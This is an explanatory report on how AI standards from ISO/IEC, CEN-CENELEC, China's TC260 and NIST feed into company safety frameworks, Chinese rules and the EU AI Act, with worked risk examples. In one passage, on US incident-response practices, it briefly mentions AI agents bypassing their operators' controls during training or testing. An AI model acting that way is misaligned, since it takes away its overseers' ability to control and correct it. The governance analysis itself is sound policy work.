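# How technical standards reach company AI safety frameworks, Chinese rules and EU law

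## Who writes AI standards and how a standard gains force

A technical standard is a document of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. A recognised body usually approves it by consensus, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Existing standards cover matters such as the dimensions of freight containers and how medical device makers analyse hazards. An international committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Its documents cover vocabulary, data quality and the testing of neural networks, and one covers how a company that builds or uses AI should organise itself.

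The organisations that write AI standards cannot fine anyone or keep a product off the market, so a standard gains force when companies or governments adopt it. AI companies refer to standards in their published safety policies. Chinese authorities use them to decide whether a chatbot may be released to the public. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act until an authority shows otherwise.

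A voluntary standard can still contain strict requirements. By convention, drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. An organisation is free to ignore a standard, but if it claims to meet the standard, it must satisfy every "shall" that applies to it.

### The bodies that write them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations in Geneva. Each has one member per country. In ISO, DIN represents Germany and the American National Standards Institute represents the US. ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, which set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, in 2017. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a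 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its products perform. The major published standards on the data sheet deal largely with terms, data, robustness and transparency. Guidance on the risks of generative AI and a standard on what to record when reporting an AI incident were still in development.

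CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national bodies of the EU states and some neighbours. They set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its brief is more political than that of SC 42. According to the Luxembourg data sheet, JTC 21's documents are "to underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, it can also adopt an international text in full. A country can staff both committees from one pool, as Luxembourg does with a national commission of 28 delegates.

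The EU recognises a third standards organisation, ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications and lets companies join directly. ETSI has published security requirements for AI systems, but it has a smaller role in standards for the AI Act because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them.

The state is much more directly involved in drafting standards in China. The Standardization Administration of China, a government body, approves national standards and represents the country in ISO and IEC. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under it and writes most of China's AI safety standards with experts from agencies, institutes and companies. National standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with GB/T are recommended.

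The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff draft a document, invite public comment, revise it and publish it. NIST has no member countries and holds no ballots, so its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is government guidance rather than a consensus standard. Companies and American legislators still often mention it alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

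### From proposal to published standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out in their joint directives how an international standard is made, with a time limit for nearly every step. A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body or another committee. The committee's P-members, the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part, then vote on the proposal, by default over 12 weeks. It passes if two thirds of those voting agree and at least five of them promise to send experts, or four if the committee has 16 P-members or fewer. A "no" vote without a written justification does not count.

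A working group of experts then writes the text. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who formally act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. When the group agrees on a working draft, it goes to the national bodies as a committee draft for eight to 16 weeks of comments. Most of the argument about content is meant to happen at this stage, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The committee circulates drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus, which the directives define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". A party that keeps up its opposition has a right to be heard and to appeal, but not to veto the draft, and the committee's leadership decides whether the opposition counts as "sustained". The chair may skip the committee-draft stage if the experts already agree.

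All national bodies then vote on the enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. Suppose 40 countries vote, 30 of them P-members, and the P-members split 20 to 10 in favour. The draft only just meets the first condition, and it meets the second only if all ten other countries vote yes. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and usually puts out a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two conditions, after which nobody may alter the technical content. Publication follows within six weeks.

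The four default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. Drafting and handling comments take up the rest of a project's time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. Before the 36 months begin, a committee may study a subject for up to two years as a preliminary item. Under these rules, a project can take about six years from first study to final vote. If the experts cannot settle everything in time, the committee may instead publish an intermediate document called a Technical Specification, as it has for several of SC 42's AI titles.

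A standard can change after publication. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while the IEC's review period ranges from three to 12 years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They consider that pace too slow for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That seems right, because many generations of such models appear within five years.

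European standards go through a similar enquiry and vote among national bodies. When a standard is meant to support an EU law, the European Commission also requests it at the start and reviews the finished text. For AI, this process has taken longer than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records a request in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Two months after the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. One measure was to ask JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's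 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, some 41 months after the original request.

Chinese national standards pass through project approval, drafting, public comment and expert review before the Standardization Administration approves them. They do not require a vote among countries, and the authority that will use a standard can press for it directly.

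### How a voluntary document comes to bind someone

A standard has the least force when it rests only on a company's own promise. A developer may announce that it follows a standard, or that its safety policy draws on one, and outsiders may have no way to check. Breaking the promise damages the company's reputation and may have legal consequences, since consumer protection law in many countries forbids false public claims.

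Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation or product meets a named standard. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates themselves; auditing firms do, and the organisation being audited pays them. Because this payment could bias the auditors, an accreditation body, usually a nationally recognised one, assesses whether they are competent and impartial. In 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. A certificate covers only the standard and scope named on it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's processes and does not show that any particular model is safe.

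Buyers can make a standard binding through a contract. If a bank or a hospital requires suppliers to be certified to the standard, a supplier without a certificate loses the sale, and one that lets its certificate lapse may be in breach of contract. This requires no legislation, and the standard binds only the parties to that contract.

A statute can order compliance with a named standard, offer a legal defence to those who comply, or only require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 only requires disclosure. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but they choose which standards to use.

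EU law uses a more formal step called citation, in which the Commission accepts a harmonised standard (a European standard written at its request to support a law) and publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. In its guidance on AI standards, the Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. The standard remains voluntary, and a company may show compliance in another way, at its own effort and risk.

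Finally, a regulator can use a standard as a checklist. In China, a provider submits a generative AI service and its safety assessment to the authorities before public launch, a procedure called filing. A standard labelled "recommended" becomes hard to avoid once officials expect the assessment to follow it.

A standard may gain force in several of these ways but not others. ISO/IEC 42001 appears in company promises, certificates and purchasing terms, but complying with it does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

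### The three destinations

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Governments and companies endorsed the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ziosi and colleagues studied the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that all five had much the same structure. Each company names the dangers it will monitor and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require particular safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against each threshold. If a model reaches one, the company must tighten security or restrict use, and designated people decide whether to release the model. In the version of Anthropic's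 framework that Ziosi and colleagues examined, these people were a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. The company writes and interprets its own policy and can amend it.

The EU AI Act is binding law, with separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models beneath many of them. The duties for systems grow with the risk: a few practices are banned, and most AI faces few duties or none. The heaviest continuing duties fall on high-risk systems, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides into two groups: safety components of products already under EU product rules, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Providers of systems for sensitive uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and providers of safety components from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European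 Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both deadlines to these dates, partly because standards were lacking. EN 18286 is a standard for the rules on AI systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that a provider that implements it gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, come under Chapter V of the Act, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. No harmonised standards exist for these rules. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested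 any and had pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. Providers that sign the code must write a Safety and Security Framework, a European version of the company safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this document must describe who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk.

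China's system has several layers. The top layer is statutes of the national legislature, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The next is administrative measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issues, often jointly with other ministries. The best known for AI are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They give providers broad duties concerning content, training data and users' rights, and require a security assessment and a filing from services that could sway public opinion. The lowest layer is supporting standards, many of them from TC260, which turn the broad duties into specific tests that a provider can run and an official can check.

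## What the main standards ask for

Most of the documents used in AI safety laws and company policies cover how an organisation manages risk. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an auditor can certify a company against it, while the others contain only recommendations or guidance.

| Document | Edition | What it is | Certification possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | 2014 | Guide for committees that write safety standards | No |
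| ISO 31000 | 2018 | Guidelines on managing any kind of risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | US government guidance on AI risk | No |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | 2024 | Companion to the NIST framework | No |

### The risk process in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

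ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, from fire to currency losses. To follow it, an organisation first needs a policy, people with defined responsibilities, and enough money and staff. Top management is ultimately responsible for managing risk, and oversight bodies supervise how it does so, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in their 2025 comparison. The organisation then works through a series of steps, illustrated below with the example of a company that uses AI software to screen job applications.

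The company begins by setting the scope, context and criteria. It writes down what the software is for, who uses it and which laws apply. The risk criteria are the rules it will use to judge whether a risk matters. For example, it might accept wrongly rejecting 2% of suitable applicants, provided the rate is no higher for women than for men. Setting the criteria first makes it harder to change them later to suit an unwelcome result.

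In risk identification, the company lists the sources of risk, the events they could cause, the consequences and the controls it already has. One source might be training data from past hiring decisions that favoured men. The event would be the rejection of a suitable woman, and the consequences could include a discrimination claim. An existing control might be a recruiter who rereads a sample of the rejected applications.

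Risk analysis means estimating how likely each event is and how serious its consequences would be. The company also considers how well its controls work and how reliable its estimates are. ISO 31000 does not prescribe a method, but a companion standard, IEC 31010, helps users choose one.

In risk evaluation, the company compares the results with its criteria. If the software wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants and the limit is 2%, the company has to decide whether to investigate further, change its plans or treat the risk.

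To treat a risk, the company may abandon the software, retrain it on better data, have recruiters check every rejection, buy insurance against legal claims or knowingly accept the risk. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and if it is still too high, the company treats it again. Throughout, the company keeps records, monitors results and consults people whose feedback should influence its decisions.

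ISO 31000 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can both follow it carefully and still reach opposite decisions about the same software.

ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the same process and adds material specific to AI. One annex lists objectives an organisation may want to protect, including fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. Another lists common sources of risk, such as the quality of training data, the degree of automation and the difficulty of explaining a system's output. A third matches the steps of the process to the stages of an AI system's life. The standard would show the hiring company where to look for problems, but the company would still have to choose its own tests and limits.

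### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. EU product safety law follows Guide 51's approach, and the AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words.

The two definitions can rank the same fault differently. Suppose the hiring company has ten vacancies and 200 applicants, 50 of them suitable. Its software has two faults. It rejects ten of the suitable applicants because it misreads career breaks, and it sends 40 unsuitable applicants to interviews that cost €100 each.

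The needless interviews cost the company €4,000. The wrongful rejections cost it much less, because 40 suitable people remain for ten jobs and it can still fill every post. If the only cost of those rejections is a 2% chance of a €50,000 legal claim, they cost €1,000 on average.

| | Wrongful rejections | Needless interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the company | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Effect on applicants | 10 of 50 suitable people lose a fair chance of a job | 40 people lose an afternoon |
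| Rank by effect on the objective of cheap recruitment | Second | First |
| Rank by probability and severity of harm | First | Second |

A company can avoid this result under ISO 31000 by making fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, so that wrongful rejections count heavily. But ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the company, while a definition based on harm focuses on the injured person from the start.

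Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, which does not fit well with the loss of a fair chance at a job. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, so it clearly covers the rejected applicants.

The definitions also affect which remedies are adequate. Insurance against discrimination claims treats the company's risk in the ISO 31000 sense but does not protect the applicants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) therefore does not count transferring or accepting risk as mitigation. The paper takes the structure of its analysis from ISO 31000 but gives priority on content to Guide 51, which it considers better suited to protecting life and physical integrity. This priority is sensible for frontier AI, because most of the people at risk have no say in the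 developer's objectives. The difference between the two definitions later made it harder to use international standards under the AI Act.

### The management system in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company can run all three systems together. The company decides which of its activities the AI management system covers. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff assess and treat risks, keep documents and make sure the people doing the work are competent. The company then audits itself, management reviews the results, and staff correct any problems.

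The standard also requires an impact assessment, in which the company considers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society. The company must take the findings into account in its risk assessment. The hiring company would therefore have to consider the ten rejected applicants even if they cost it almost nothing, but it would still decide how much weight to give them.

Annex A contains 38 controls, which are measures for keeping risk in check. They come under nine headings:

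- AI policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of AI systems
- data
- information for users and others
- use of AI systems
- relations with suppliers and customers

The controls are general. Under one, the company defines requirements for data quality and makes sure its data meets them, but the control sets no level of quality. Under another, the company provides a way for people to report concerns about its role with respect to an AI system.

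A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against the annex for omissions, and adds its own if needed. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. If the hiring company bought its software from a supplier, it might exclude several controls on development and explain that it does not develop the software itself.

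An auditor checks whether the reasons are sound and whether the company does what the statement describes. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls. A company need not publish its statement of applicability, so customers of the frontier developers that have been certified may see only the certificate, which does not show which safeguards the auditor examined.

### The NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile

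Congress ordered the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size and in any sector, and the first part sets out what makes an AI system trustworthy. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), such a system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
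- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful biases managed

The second part describes four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and it applies at every stage. "Map" means establishing the context, so the hiring company would describe the purpose of its software, the people it affects and the ways it could fail. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, for example by comparing rejection rates for men and women. "Manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and watching the system once it is in use.

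NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result to aim for. As with ISO 31000, the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST's definition of risk falls between the two international ones. It combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. The harms NIST considers include those to individuals and society as well as to the organisation.

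In an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, West, Hubbard and Friedman used the four functions to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and several broader policy documents. They found considerable overlap and concluded that the frameworks complement one another. A company that has done the work for one can probably reuse much of it for another.

A profile adapts the NIST framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST released the final Generative AI Profile in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, confident false statements, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright. For these risks, NIST suggests just over 200 actions,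 each linked to a subcategory of the main framework. The profile thus adds some of the dangers that frontier developers worry about to the framework, along with many everyday ones.

NIST is now revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in a presentation to its advisory committee, and in August its website still described the revision as in progress, so version 1.0 appears to remain the current text. The instruction does not mention the profile, but NIST may have to change it too to keep the two documents consistent, because the profile's 12 risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

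NIST is extending the framework to new sectors. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### What the older documents leave out

Guide 51 and ISO 31000 appeared years before general-purpose models came into wide use. ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework date from 2023, but their drafters had done much of the work before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) describes the two ISO/IEC AI standards as addressing mainly narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Of the documents in the table, only the Generative AI Profile was written with the newer models in mind.

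In the first step of the risk process, an organisation states the intended use of its system. This takes one sentence for hiring software, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that millions of users and other companies will do with it. Without a known use, it is hard to estimate who might be harmed or how often.

The older documents also give no guidance on testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 and never run such a test, unless its own risk identification led it to do so. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues also noted that risk management standards rarely provide for testing by outside parties, and that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents.

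Better drafting would close only some of these gaps. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems of poor implementation from questions that scientists have not yet settled. A committee can write a clause on incident reporting fairly easily, but it cannot standardise a reliable test for a dangerous ability until researchers know how to build one.

### NIST's drafts on frontier models

The AI Safety Institute, which the US government set up within NIST in 2023, tried to fill part of this gap. In July 2024 it published NIST AI 800-1, draft guidelines on misuse risk from "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also pose serious risks to security or public safety.

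The first draft had seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, make sure it was under control before release, respond to misuse afterwards and tell the public about this work. These objectives were much closer to a company safety framework than anything in ISO 31000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted them to follow a model's life from the assessment before training to the analysis after an incident (*Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*).

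The institute published a second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version seems to have followed. As of December 2025, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed nothing after the two consultations.

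In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In March 2026 CAISI said its aims included spreading the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. It continued to test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and agreements with frontier developers gave it access to models before and after release.

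NIST's later documents in the AI 800 series focus more on measurement than on management. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. CAISI took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the aim is to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible.

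AI 800-3, the subject of NIST's *New Report*, covers the statistics of such tests. A score usually gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly, but evaluators often want to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a simple calculation shows that its accuracy on a much larger set could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. A developer whose safety threshold was 75% could not tell whether the model had reached it. AI 800-3 tests a statistical method that also estimates how difficult each question is. In its tests, which used simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method gave correct estimates and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

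AI 800-4 concerns monitoring after release. NIST drew on workshops and a literature review to collect current practices and unsolved problems.

NIST also has a more direct route into international standards. In a pilot project on "zero drafts", its staff write an early text, collect public comments and work with others to submit it to a standards body. By March 2026 they had released outlines on testing AI systems and on documenting datasets and models. If a committee takes up one of these texts, a consensus standard will start from a draft written by the US government.

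The names changed again in autumn 2026. An executive order in late September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", but gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST began publishing new AI documents in a series called SP 2400.

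One of these documents, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), also concerns misuse. Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without one. CAISSI released the draft on 24 November 2026, and it is open for comment until 22 February.

The draft's number suggests that it may replace AI 800-1. The 2025 edition of NIST's report on attacks against machine learning was numbered AI 100-2, and NIST (2026) issued the draft of the new edition as SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. If the new draft does replace AI 800-1, its title suggests a narrower scope, because measuring uplift is only one part of managing misuse.

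CAISSI has few resources for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to the same article, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped.

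ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISSI and two security agencies issued in October for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the government also planned that month to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that closer White House control could soften the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

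## How company safety frameworks adopt standards by choice

Company safety frameworks began outside the standards bodies. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt written rules for keeping the risks of their most capable models at an acceptable level. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic was the first to try the idea. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023.

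The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic called the safeguards AI Safety Levels and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place in time.

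The British government then asked other leading developers to publish safety policies for the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The accompanying paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, said that practice was still evolving and that the government wanted to complement the work of standards organisations. It did not ask companies to wait for a standard or follow an existing one.

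### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies turned the request into a public promise by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East and included Zhipu AI of China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

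Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explains how it will keep risks below them, and states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

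*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, mentions international standards once. In paragraph V, the companies promise to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science". The paragraph names no standard. The companies agreed to help write standards, but a company could take a standard into account by reading it and still decide not to follow it.

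The rules on thresholds do not mention standards. Under them, companies should set thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements that bind those governments. One such agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans biological weapons but does not define how much help an AI model may give someone who wants to make one. Each company therefore had to work out its own limit.

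Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

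### The standards that Anthropic and OpenAI name

The strength of a reference to a standard depends on the wording. Certification is the strongest claim, because an outside auditor has checked it. A company that says its practices are "aligned with" a standard claims they are similar to it without saying how similar. "Informed by" is weaker still and may mean only that staff read the standard.

The table lists the main outside documents that Anthropic and OpenAI name in their frameworks and related announcements. It includes other companies' frameworks because OpenAI cites them much as it cites standards.

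| Where the company names it | Outside document or scheme | What it covers there | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguard plans, October 2024 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Oversight of security programmes | "aligned with" |
| Anthropic, safeguard plans, October 2024 | SLSA | Security of software builds | "leverage" |
| Anthropic, announcement, January 2025 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Certified |
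| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | RAND security level 4 | Security, in advice to the whole industry | "roughly in line with" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, FedRAMP | Security | "align with" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Work by the Cloud Security Alliance and AI updates to NIST SP 800-218 | Future security standards for AI | "may also provide frameworks" |
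| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Choice of which abilities to track | "informed in part by" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | "parallels" |

Nearly all the references to standards and similar schemes concern information security. The exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a governance standard that Anthropic names in an announcement rather than in its safety framework.

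OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places its four main references in an appendix on security controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems. SOC 2 is a type of report on an accountant's examination of a service company's controls. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, and FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use.

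These schemes were written for ordinary computer systems, but they also address a central worry about frontier models, which is that someone will steal their weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR found measures to protect weights in 11 of the 12 published frameworks. Long-established standards on access, logging and staff accounts are useful for this protection, and auditors already know how to check such controls.

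The word "align" is imprecise, and an outsider cannot use OpenAI's framework to list the controls the company has promised to maintain. NIST's catalogue has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, with different baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and OpenAI does not say which baseline it uses. Once a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level, the company requires outside auditors to check its security regularly for "compliance with relevant standards", but it does not name the standards.

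Anthropic's references to ISO/IEC 27001 and SLSA, a set of levels for protecting software from tampering, were weaker in another way. They still appear on the policy's web page, where Anthropic (2026) describes its October 2024 plans as non-binding. Version 3.4 of the policy itself, effective 8 July 2026, contains no reference to any ISO, IEC or NIST standard.

The RAND benchmark in that version comes from a research organisation rather than a standards body. It has five security levels, based on which attackers a developer can withstand, and level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes level 4 in its recommendations for two capability thresholds, one for novel chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. But Anthropic addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and writes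 that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed lists

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that a risk is under control. For example, if a model could help people with basic training make biological weapons, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

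This approach lets a company replace a safeguard when researchers find a better one. It also leaves less room for standards, because a standard consists mostly of fixed requirements. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations or auditors might review developers' arguments until governments set up a stronger system.

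Without a common standard, Anthropic measures its safeguards partly against its own earlier ones and partly against its competitors'. It promises that its filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". It also promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own models if necessary. Anthropic must therefore estimate its competitors' level of protection, often from incomplete information. A shared standard with a clear minimum would make the comparison much easier.

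Anthropic has also changed its policy often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes were minor, but version 3.0, in February 2026, changed a basic commitment to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. No standards committee had to approve the change, because Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

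According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework too, after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 of the framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at that level. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them, and it named no outside standard that could supply them.

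Both companies address legal requirements in separate documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, so their voluntary frameworks do not contain all of their references to standards.

### Where the capability thresholds come from

Companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons differ in what they measure. If companies took their thresholds from standards, several of them would probably use the same definitions. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and, for the other companies, the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

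| Company | How it defines or assesses the danger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model adds expected harm on a severe scale compared with a baseline without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Four risk levels, depending on the user's expertise and how much the model helps |
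| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario that Meta has identified |
| Amazon | The model could guide malicious actors in developing such weapons |
| xAI | Heavy use of scores on quantitative benchmarks |

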